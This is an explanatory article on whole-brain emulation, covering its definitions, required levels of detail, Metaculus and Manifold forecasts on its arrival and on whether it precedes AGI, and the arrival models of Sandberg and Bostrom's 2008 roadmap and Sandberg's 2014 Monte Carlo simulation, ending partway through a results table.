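# Whole-brain emulation timelines, and the Metaculus forecasts on emulation versus other routes to human-level AI

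## What whole-brain emulation is and what a forecast of it must specify

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model so that it works the way the original brain did. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has yet done it convincingly for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. Published guesses about when a human brain will run on a computer differ by decades, partly because people disagree about neuroscience and hardware, but also in good part because they use the same name for different events.

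Most of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap drawn up at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop in May 2007. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviewed what had changed. Its five authors are Niccolò Zanichelli, a computational biologist; Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the project; Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student at MIT; Philip Shiu, who built a working model of the fruit fly's brain; and Anton Arkhipov, who leads mouse-brain modelling at the Allen Institute in Seattle. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting everyone in the overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, though they say the number is hard to pin down. If it is roughly right, one large funder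 or a handful of departures could shift the arrival date by years, and extrapolating from past trends would not predict the shift.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is software that reproduces the low-level workings of one machine on another. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that mimics the internal causes of those results at a chosen level of description.

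They also give a formal version. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t), according to two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so a model that produces the right outputs only through the choice of G is not an emulation.

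Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, so a brain very plausibly contains some. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would behave in a way the original might have, so nobody could test an emulation by checking whether it does exactly what the original would have done next.

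Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, and might fool a reader. But a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, too little to determine what was happening in it. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

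Even specialists use the term "brain simulation" inconsistently. Schons calls large language models successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), but says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. They are not emulations under either usage.

A forecast must also define "whole." Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents. This threshold concerns only the number of neurons, so a model could meet it even if all its connections were wrong.

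### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record a living animal's neurons as it perceives and acts, and sometimes switch particular neurons on or off to see the effect. They then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, which Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe as the complete map of a brain's synaptic connections.

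Modellers then represent each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters. The connectome determines which neurons can influence which, and the recordings help to set the parameters it doesn't determine, such as how readily a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse acts. Finally, modellers run the model in a simulated or robotic body and can compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's. They test the model on recordings that they did not use to fit it.

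Imaging at this resolution destroys the brain, so any recording of that individual must be made beforehand. A team that later discovers it missed an important molecule cannot measure it in that brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that whole-brain emulation can succeed without a theory of how thought arises. A full inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, should be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is needed to decide which data matter and to recognise a good result. The hypothesis lets people treat emulation as an engineering project and forecast it by extrapolating imaging speed, tracing cost and computing power. If it is false, those trends are of little use for predicting the date.

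A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion. The count grows roughly 500-fold from worm to fly and again from fly to mouse, then about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. For imaging, volume matters more than neuron count, and the difference in volume is even larger. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, a human brain is about 30 million times the size of a fly's.

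### How much detail the copy needs

An emulation copies a brain at some level of detail and ignores everything finer. The roadmap sets out eleven levels, numbered from coarsest to finest and adapted from a scale that John Fiala proposed at the Oxford workshop.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Functional modules, brain regions, or the averaged activity of neurons and groups of neurons |
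| 4 (spiking network) | When neurons fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 (metabolome) | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 (proteome) | The above, plus protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8–9 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes and their places in the cell |
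| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

Emulating a brain in finer detail takes far more computing power but requires less understanding of how the brain works. The physics of a neuron's membrane is complicated but fairly well known, whereas nobody can write down what a whole brain region computes.

Whole-brain emulation is possible only if details below some level do not affect the behaviour above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a programmer can reproduce an old machine's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. A model of a turbulent fluid cannot leave out the small eddies, because turbulence lacks scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains also lack it, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

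In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that parts of the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and already interested in the idea, but later work has relied on it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) wrote that the required resolution "is not known" and had his program draw it at random from a distribution centred on the workshop's answer. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as open. They say that besides neurons and synapses, an emulation might or might not need to include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and the diffusion of signalling molecules.

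The question remains open because answering it requires measuring nearly everything in one animal's brain, then testing which measurements a good model can do without. No such dataset exists. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution, and wiring and activity data from the same individual are rare.

The level of detail in the neuron model affects the cost of every stage of emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, estimates that a model that divides each neuron into compartments needs roughly a hundred times as much computing as one that treats each neuron as a single point. A more detailed model also needs more measurements per neuron, which makes scanning slower and more expensive.

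Schons proposes a minimum list of requirements, since no official one exists: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (the changes in wiring by which a brain learns). No existing model of any animal meets all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues separate what makes a model an emulation from how faithful the emulation is, so a model that met every requirement could still be a poor copy.

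### Three finishing lines

"The first human brain emulation" can refer to at least three achievements, and many years might separate them.

The easiest is a human-scale model that runs for seconds or minutes. By neuron count alone, this has already been done. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of biological time and took about ten hours, or 1/120th of natural speed. By the definitions above, the model was a simulation. The team had to guess its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure.

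A short run with a real human connectome would be a much greater feat, but it could still leave out learning if the modeller fixed every synapse at its scanned strength. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, such a model might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, and most expert dates for human emulation refer to something like this.

The next threshold is a generic working human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it does not copy any particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. Plasticity makes this threshold much harder to reach than a short run. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and form and vanish over days and weeks.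 To learn the rules governing these changes, researchers would want to watch the same synapses in an intact brain over that time, but the imaging methods with enough resolution can each capture them only once.

Readers can easily lose track of which kind of emulation a date refers to. The LessWrong essay treats Schons's own estimate as a date for a generic brain with frozen synapses, which could not form new memories. But Schons lists plasticity among the things any viable emulation must include, so his date may be for an emulation that can form them.

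The most demanding of the three is a personality-preserving emulation, which has a particular person's memories and character and continues to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as individual if it keeps most of that person's memories and skills and its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other's. Wiring data pooled from different brains would not be enough, since the memories presumably lie in the details of one person's synapses. Small errors in the learning rules would also matter more. The LessWrong essay compares their effect to that of long-term drug use, with the person still recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality altered. Schons calls the accuracy such a copy would need "absolutely unclear". Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether it would be conscious or would count as the same person.

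The wording of a forecasting question can settle some of this. Metaculus is a website that collects and scores its users' probability forecasts. The title of its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) could equally refer to a generic brain or a particular person's. *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, its question on whether emulation will come before other human-level AI, requires a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human". An emulation that ran for only a few seconds would therefore not count, but the emulation does not have to be a copy of a particular person.

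### Reading a forecast date

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many years. The single year people quote is usually the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it. The interquartile range, from the 25th percentile to the 75th, holds the middle half of the probability. The other half is split equally between earlier and later dates, so an arrival outside the range would not be very surprising.

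Many emulation dates are also conditional, sometimes on emulation arriving at all. Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios for the growth of computing, scanning and neuroscience. His median arrival year was 2064, with quartiles at 2053 and 2080, "if it ever arrives". In 20% of the scenarios it never did, because computers stopped improving too soon. Including those scenarios reduces the chance of emulation from 25% to 20% by 2053, from 50% to 40% by 2064, and from 75% to 60% by 2080. The overall median then falls between 2064 and 2080.

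A second run of the same model shows how misleading a date conditional on success can be. With older data on computing costs, emulation became much less likely, with 51% of scenarios failing, yet the median date among the successes was earlier, at 2059. Because more than half the scenarios failed, there is no overall median. Sandberg warned against taking the failure rates seriously as estimates, and both runs assume that the neuroscience can be solved.

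Other forecasts depend on other conditions. Schons's date assumes that someone first successfully emulates a brain of under a million neurons. The LessWrong essay's "decades away" assumes that nobody first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive abilities. Metaculus will void its question on which route comes first if neither has succeeded by 2060, so that question's percentages apply only if one does by then. On date questions, Metaculus can leave the upper end of the range open, which lets forecasters assign probability beyond the last year on the scale. The probability they put there combines the chance that emulation comes later with the chance that it never happens.

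## The Metaculus forecasts: when emulation arrives and whether it comes first

In October 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, with a quarter of the probability before 2042. Users of the site also gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The median date and the 1% suggest that other AI will reach human level long before emulation arrives, but it isn't obvious how the 1% fits with a one-in-four chance of emulation before 2042.

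### How Metaculus produces a number

Anyone with a Metaculus account can forecast. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over future years for a date question. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the community prediction. It takes the median for a yes-or-no question, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and merges users' distributions into a single weighted distribution for a date question. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones, and it excludes bots' forecasts from the prediction by default.

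A forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it. In Metaculus's example, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. One withdrawal can move the prediction on a question with a few dozen active forecasters, but it has little effect when there are a thousand.

Metaculus forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes, and many do it for fun. They buy no shares and stake no money, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, so the site is not a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

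The difference matters most for experts. A trader who is sure that a price is wrong can bet heavily and move it, but a Metaculus user can't, so an expert's forecast counts for no more than a novice's made on the same day. In *Metaculus and medians*, a forum discussion of the site, one critic finds it hard to take Metaculus seriously for this reason. The discussion also shows an advantage of using a median, which is that a crank who would keep doubling a bet in a market has little effect on it.

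Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second figure that gave more weight to users with better track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was barely more accurate than the plain version. Metaculus reported Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108 respectively (the score measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better). So counting everyone equally seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary questions. It is much less clear whether that holds for a question about neuroscience, where general forecasting skill and knowledge of the field are different things.

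### When: the date question

Metaculus opened the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* on 29 June 2019. By October 2025 it had 173 forecasters. The median forecast was November 2073, with an interquartile range from January 2042 to 2207.

The Metaculus median has barely moved in recent readings. In November 2025 it was still November 2073, while another 2025 reading put it at March 2073, with a range of December 2041 to 2204. The eight-month difference is small for a forecast 48 years ahead. Both readings had 173 forecasters, so the change probably came from a few existing users revising their forecasts or from older forecasts losing weight.

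The forecast's median is in 2073, but on average the years before then each get more probability the earlier they are. The first quarter of the probability covers about 16 years, from late 2025 to January 2042, or roughly 1.5% a year. The second quarter covers almost 32 years, at about 0.8% a year, and the third covers more than 130 years, at about 0.2% a year. People often shorten the forecast to "the 2070s", which is misleading because Metaculus users do not think emulation is especially likely to arrive in that decade.

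Forecasters could produce such a shape by mixing two scenarios. In one, powerful AI arrives soon and helps people build emulations within a decade or so. In the other, the problem takes centuries to solve or is never solved. Neither scenario makes 2073 especially likely. This is a guess about the forecasters' reasoning, and the combined figures can't confirm it, because the range can be just as wide when users are fairly sure but disagree as when each is very unsure.

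The question's title doesn't define success, so one user may be predicting when an emulation will first run for a few seconds, and another when one will function as a working mind. The median combines both kinds of forecast.

A companion Metaculus question, *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), asks for the largest number of people who will be uploaded in any five-year period. In autumn 2025, when the median for the date question was November 2073, the companion question's 52 forecasters had a median of 93,700, with an interquartile range from 649 to 17 million. They therefore treat the first success as weak evidence about whether emulation ever becomes common, so the date question can't be used to predict when emulated people will matter to society.

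### Whether it comes first: the first-route question

The older Metaculus question, which opened on 6 November 2016, is *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* Its background text cites *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations, or "ems", that arrive before other advanced AI.

The question resolves yes if someone creates a viable emulated human before another form of human-level digital intelligence exists. Metaculus requires the emulation to use "direct simulation of the neural connectome", plus any further physical detail that proves necessary. Brain-like AI is built on principles learned from neuroscience without copying a brain, so the question would resolve no if it reached human level first.

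The criteria are also stricter for emulation, which has to be functioning, lasting and sane, than for other AI, which only has to equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". An administrator who read "most" literally could resolve the question no while AI still fell short of people in some respects. That makes a low probability of emulation coming first somewhat easier to justify than if both had to produce a complete human-like mind.

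The question originally would have resolved negatively if there were no AGI by 2060. On 20 October 2018 Metaculus edited it to resolve as ambiguous in that case, which means that nobody gets a score. Suppose a user gave emulation a 1% chance of succeeding first by 2060 and thought there was a 50% chance that neither kind of system would exist by then. The edit raised the right forecast for that user from 1% to 2%, because cases in which neither system exists no longer count. Anyone who forecast in the first two years and never updated was answering a slightly different question, although the recency weighting will have reduced their influence.

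An earlier copy of the question showed a community prediction of 1.5% from 429 forecasters, with a range of 1% to 3%. In 2025, when there were 434 forecasters, the prediction was 1.3% in one reading and 1% in another. Unlike the range on a date question, this range describes how much users' answers differ, so about three quarters of the weighted forecasts were at 3% or lower. Forecasters agree closely, and the drop from 1.5% to 1% is too small to count as a change of view.

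The question was still open in October 2025, but it will probably resolve long before the date question does. In a mid-2026 listing, Metaculus users' median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with an interquartile range from March 2028 to October 2036. If that forecast is even roughly right, the 2060 clause will never apply.

### Companion questions and two bets

Other Metaculus questions frame the same contest differently. One is whether mind uploading will happen before AGI. *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (Aldred, 2024) sets a later deadline. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, contributed two more. *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning* concerns the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's large models. *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* concerns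 their bet on whether ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI built from scratch.

| Question | Reading | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading before AGI | October 2025 | 1% | 88 |
| | Mid-2026 | 0.5% | 92 |
| Mind uploading by five years after AGI | December 2024 | 1.5% | 49 |
| | November 2025 | 1% | 76 |
| | Mid-2026 | 4.5% | 85 |
| First AGI based on deep learning | Autumn 2024 | 95% | 267 |
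| Hanson wins his bet with Barnett | Autumn 2024 | 3% | 71 |

The forecasts on whether emulation comes first range from 0.5% to 3%. The deep-learning forecast is consistent with that range. An emulation copied from a scanned brain would not be a deep-learning system in the usual sense, so a 95% chance of deep learning leaves 5% for emulation and all other alternatives combined.

That 95% is a median. The mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have entered much lower numbers. By the mean, the alternatives to deep learning have a combined chance of about 15%, three times the 5% implied by the median. The narrow range on the first-route question suggests that it has no sizable minority of this kind.

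In December 2024 the middle half of forecasts on the five-year question ran from 0.1% to 30%, so about a quarter of the users gave uploading within five years of AGI at least a 30% chance, and another quarter gave it 0.1% or less. When opinion splits like this, there can be few forecasts near the median, so a handful of people can move it a long way. The median rose from 1% to 4.5% with only nine more forecasters. The rise might reflect new thinking about what advanced AI could do for neuroscience, but it might equally reflect which users happened to make a forecast.

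The bet with Barnett concerns which kind of system comes first. The published terms of Hanson's separate bet with Joshua Fox show how much the wording can matter. That bet concerns which kind of AGI will dominate first, judged at the first moment when machine intelligences of human level or better control more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls most of the machines' share. The loser pays whatever $3,000, invested in S&P 500 index funds when they made the bet, is worth by then. The bet is void if its terms make little sense by that time, for instance if nobody can tell which devices control which others.

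Hanson and Fox later added a rule for mixed cases. They will judge whether the winning systems are closer to an emulation of the cell connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms found in AI journals. So Hanson could win with systems derived from brain scans that no longer strictly count as emulations.

Hanson could also win the bet even if emulation didn't come first. If engineers built AGI first but emulations then spread faster, emulations might control most of the machine computing power at the decisive moment. Conversely, a single expensive emulation could arrive first without affecting the bet. Hanson and Fox bet at even odds, which suggests that Hanson thought his side had at least about a 50% chance, but he also said that the main benefit would come from others declaring their odds. The bet is evidence that one informed person disagreed with the Metaculus crowd,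 though about a related but different event.

### Manifold's play-money markets

Most prices on uploading at Manifold, a play-money prediction market, are much more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasts. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer before 2075* stood at 74%, while Metaculus users gave roughly even odds of any full emulation by about the same date. Manifold's figure is higher even though its criteria are stricter. The market resolves yes only if a journal or research institution announces that a particular person's memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self are running on a computer, and at least ten researchers with doctorates or the equivalent endorse the claim.

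Manifold's probability for an earlier deadline was also high. Its market *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer before 2045* stood at 42%, whereas the Metaculus date forecast gives a 25% chance by the start of 2042. Manifold's *Human whole brain emulation before 2100* stood at 80%, even though it requires more than three quarters of philosophers of mind to agree that the uploaded person's identity has survived, which might not happen even if the technology worked perfectly.

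These markets are not very consistent with one another. Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* spreads its probability over several deadlines and puts 34% on the years before 2040. Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* puts 10% on the same deadline, but its test is harsher. The scan must capture at least 90% of the synapses, neurons and glial cells, and the copy must recall ten verified memories and score within 5% of the original person on a set of tests. The harsher test could account for some of the gap, but in a busy market, traders who noticed such a gap would have a reason to trade against whichever price looked wrong.

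The six markets discussed here have only six to 19 traders each. Traders in the market with the 2045 deadline had exchanged about 89 units of play money, less than a tenth of the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user.

Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* shows how far such a price can differ from informed opinion. It had seven traders and stood at 38%. In the comments, Daniel Eth, who has published two papers on emulation, worked out his own figure. He put the chance of emulation arriving before any other AGI at around 3%, and the chance of its arriving first and before 2053 at around 1%. He guessed at a 60% chance of AGI by 2053, which leaves a 40% chance of none. His probability for the market was therefore about 1% divided by 40%, or 2.5%, roughly a fifteenth of the price.

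A trader who shares Eth's view has little incentive to correct the market, because the play money would be tied up until 2053. The incentive is also weak in the market with the 2075 deadline, where a user argues in the longest comment that uploading is "almost impossible" while the price is 74%. Prices in thin markets with distant deadlines can stay too high or too low for a long time, so these add very little to the evidence on dates.

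Eth's 3%, on the other hand, is some evidence. He writes that he used to be much more optimistic about emulation coming before AGI, and his estimate ended up close to the Metaculus crowd's.

### Whether the forecasts agree with one another

The first-route forecast puts a limit on how the date forecast can work. Let E be the date of the first human emulation and A the date of the first non-emulation AGI. Then

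P(E before 2042) = P(E before 2042 and before A) + P(E before 2042 but after A)

The date question puts the left side at 25%. The first term on the right can be at most 1%, because emulation has only a 1% chance of coming first, so the second term must be at least 24%. If the two forecasts described one set of beliefs, almost all the probability of emulation before 2042 would come from scenarios in which AGI arrives first.

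The 2060 clause makes this limit slightly tighter, because the 1% applies only if an emulation or another AGI exists by then. An emulation that arrives first and before 2042 also arrives first and before 2060. The unconditional chance of the latter is 1% multiplied by the chance that an emulation or another AGI arrives by 2060, so it can't exceed 1%. The clause also means that the first-route question gives no information about which route would come first after 2060, and more than half of the date forecast's probability falls after that year.

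Aldred's question can be used to test the 24%. Its title is about whether uploading will *have happened* five years after AGI, which on a natural reading includes any upload before AGI. In November 2025 this question and the one about uploading before AGI both stood at 1%. Taken literally, these forecasts imply no chance that the first upload comes in the five years after AGI. At least 24 percentage points of the date forecast would then have to be for a first upload more than five years after AGI but before 2042, which requires AGI before 2037.

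The mid-2026 figure of 4.5% reduces the 24 points to 20.5, which eases the strain a little. Metaculus users gave about a 75% chance that the first general AI would arrive by October 2036. Dividing 20.5 by 75 gives about 27%, so if AGI comes by then, there must be at least about a 27% chance that emulation arrives more than five years after it but before 2042.

If AGI arrives in November 2030, the median date, the chance of an emulation would average a little under 1% a year for the first five years, then more than 4% a year for the next six. With the 2025 figure of 1%, the chance would be almost zero for five years and then about 5% a year. If AGI arrived in 2034, emulation would have fewer than three years left to meet both conditions.

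These forecasts don't contradict each other, since somebody could believe that even very capable AI would need years of laboratory work before it could scan and test a human brain. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts several years rather than several months. But it would be odd for so many people to expect so little in the first five years and so much in the next six.

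A more likely explanation is the way Metaculus combines answers. It merges forecasters' whole distributions on date questions, so a confident minority affects the result in proportion to its size. For yes-or-no questions it takes the median, which the same minority may not change at all. Suppose that, of 100 equally weighted forecasters, 30 give an 80% chance of emulation by 2042 and 70 give a 1% chance. The merged forecast is about 25% and the median is 1%, even though no forecaster's views are inconsistent. The wide split on Aldred's question in December 2024 suggests that such a minority exists. If it does, the merged forecast of a 25% chance before 2042 may match few forecasters' own estimates.

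The questions also differ in their wording and their forecasters. "Mind uploading" usually means copying a particular person, whereas a generic brain might satisfy the date question. A forecaster who sets a low bar for AGI will expect it sooner, so uploading would have to arrive sooner to fall within the following five years. Aldred's question lists 1 January 2036 as both its closing date and its resolution date. Metaculus treats listed resolution dates as approximate, but a forecaster who took this one literally would consider only the years to 2036. There is no reason to think that the 173 forecasters on the date question are the same people as the 85 on Aldred's, or even similar to them.

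### How much weight the numbers can bear

Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. It reports that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Its community prediction beat 99.5% of entrants in a large forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024, and its forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections were more accurate than those of real-money markets. These questions resolved within months, or a few years at most. The results show that pooling opinions works when forecasters have polls, trends and frequent feedback, but nobody can yet have a comparable record on technologies fifty years away.

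The groups are small as well. On Metaculus, 173 people have forecast the date of human emulation, compared with about 1,900 for the date of the first general AI. A group of 173 people who knew the subject would be an excellent panel, but specialists are probably a small part of this one, because Metaculus does not select forecasters for their knowledge of neuroscience and very few people work directly on emulation.

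Old forecasts are a bigger worry. The recency weighting works well when new forecasts keep coming in, but on a quiet question it mostly favors old forecasts over even older ones. The date question opened in 2019, before large language models had changed most people's expectations about AI. If many users made a forecast then and never updated it, the 2073 median partly reflects what people expected in 2019. Users can make an unchanged forecast count as recent by reaffirming it, but few have much reason to do so on a question like this.

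They have little reason because the score is so far away. Metaculus will accept forecasts on the date question until the end of 2100 and has scheduled its resolution for 2300. If the median is right, somebody who forecast in 2025 will wait 48 years for a score. Even that score will be diluted because, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages a user's score over the whole planned life of a question and counts the time between an early resolution and the closing date as zero. The companion question on numbers of uploaded people closes in 2030, seventy years before its scheduled resolution, so nobody will be able to update their forecasts for most of the period it covers.

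Forecasts on the first-route question are much more likely to be tested, since the arrival of AGI would settle it. But the scoring gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between very low probabilities. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. On its main scale, 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100. A user who enters 1% gets about 99 points if the answer is no and loses 564 if it is yes. A user who enters 0.1% gets 99.9 or loses 897. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% but enters 1% therefore gives up only about one point on average. So the 1% means "very unlikely", and its difference from the 0.5% or 3% on the neighbouring questions means little.

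## Models that calculate an arrival date

People who build arrival models list what an emulation needs, estimate when each item will be ready, and calculate a date from the estimates. A reader who doubts the date can then look for the estimate responsible. Metaculus, by contrast, publishes its forecasters' dates without their reasons. Most of the calculated dates that people quote come from the 2008 Oxford roadmap, which estimated when computers would be powerful enough, and a simulation that Sandberg published in 2014.

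### The roadmap's hardware dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for each level of detail by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the number of arithmetic operations each part takes per update, and the number of updates per second. For level 5, electrophysiology, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments (short stretches of neuron, each with its own voltage), 1,000 operations per compartment per update, and 10,000 updates per second. That comes to 10²² operations per second for a brain running at natural speed.

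They then estimated when $1 million would buy that much computing. Their cautious estimate assumes that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers, and their optimistic estimate assumes that it grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
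| 3 (averaged activity of groups of neurons) | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 (spiking network) | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 (metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 (proteome) | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 (protein complexes) | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |

They estimated that memory would be an easier requirement to meet, with $1 million buying enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029.

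The supercomputer dates appear to contain an error. They are correct only if the calculation starts from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008, roughly the speed of Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that cost about $100 million. One million dollars would have bought a hundredth of that speed. At the roadmap's own rate of progress, the $1 million dates should therefore be about seven years later, around 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5. A smaller error affects level 4, where the listed inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom meant these as order-of-magnitude estimates and noted that a tenfold error shifts a date by only about five years.

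Both dates for level 3 have passed, and so has the 2019 date for level 4. The underlying extrapolation has held up fairly well. Zanichelli and colleagues find that peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years over the past three decades, which means a tenfold gain every 4.2 years. That is closer to the roadmap's optimistic trend than to its cautious one, although it measures speed, not price. But reaching a hardware date has not meant having a working model, even as a computing exercise. The Fudan team's human-scale model of 2024 ran much more slowly than a real brain, even with far too few synapses.

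Smaller brains provide a better test, because the dates calculated for their hardware passed long ago. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that enough computing power to emulate a honeybee's brain would arrive 51 years before enough for a human's on the cautious trend, and 30 years before on the optimistic one. That gives a honeybee date of about 1990 on either trend at level 4, and 2017 on the cautious trend or 2003 on the optimistic one at level 5. They wrote in 2008 that nothing seemed to prevent an attempt to emulate an invertebrate. Nobody has convincingly emulated one since, so something other than computing power has been missing.

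Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in the roadmap that, if electrophysiological detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They gave no probability for this, and their table covers only computer hardware. They expected the most likely constraints to be raw computing power and funding for large scanning facilities.

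### How Sandberg's 2014 model works

Sandberg later added the missing pieces in a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution. Each run has seven steps.

1. The program draws the required level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level, and converts it into a computing requirement using the roadmap's figures.
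2. It draws a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1–10 million comes up as often as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It draws a future for computing power per dollar by resampling historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve, which climbs almost exponentially and then levels off. Hardware is ready when power per dollar, multiplied by the budget, reaches the requirement.
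4. It picks a year within the next 30 in which research on scanning and interpreting whole brains starts in earnest.
5. It draws the time from that start to a successful human scan from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the draw is negative, the program drops the minus sign.
6. It draws the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a running model, again counted from the research start. This distribution is much broader, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
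7. It takes the latest of the three dates:

T(arrival) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

Suppose a run draws a budget of $100 million and level 5, which requires 10²² operations per second. Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose also that a dollar bought 10⁷ in 2014, and that this run's curve rises tenfold every four years before it levels off. Hardware needs seven tenfold steps, or 28 years, and is ready in 2042. If research starts in 2026 and takes 10 years for scanning and 25 for neuroscience, scanning is ready in 2036 and emulation arrives in 2051, when the neuroscience is ready.

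If only the level of detail changes, from 5 to 6, the computing requirement rises a thousandfold. Sufficient hardware arrives 12 years later, in 2054, and so does emulation. Emulation is delayed by only three years because, at level 5, the hardware was ready nine years before emulation arrived. If computing power had levelled off at 10¹⁶ operations per second per dollar, a tenth of what level 6 requires at this budget, emulation would never arrive in this run.

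### What the runs produced

Sandberg's main set of 100,000 runs produced the 2064 median, with a 2.4% chance of arrival before 2040. The dates in the table below exclude runs in which hardware was never good enough. He repeated the exercise with older computing data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and again with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| | Main run | Older computing data | Plain exponential |
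|---|---|---|---|
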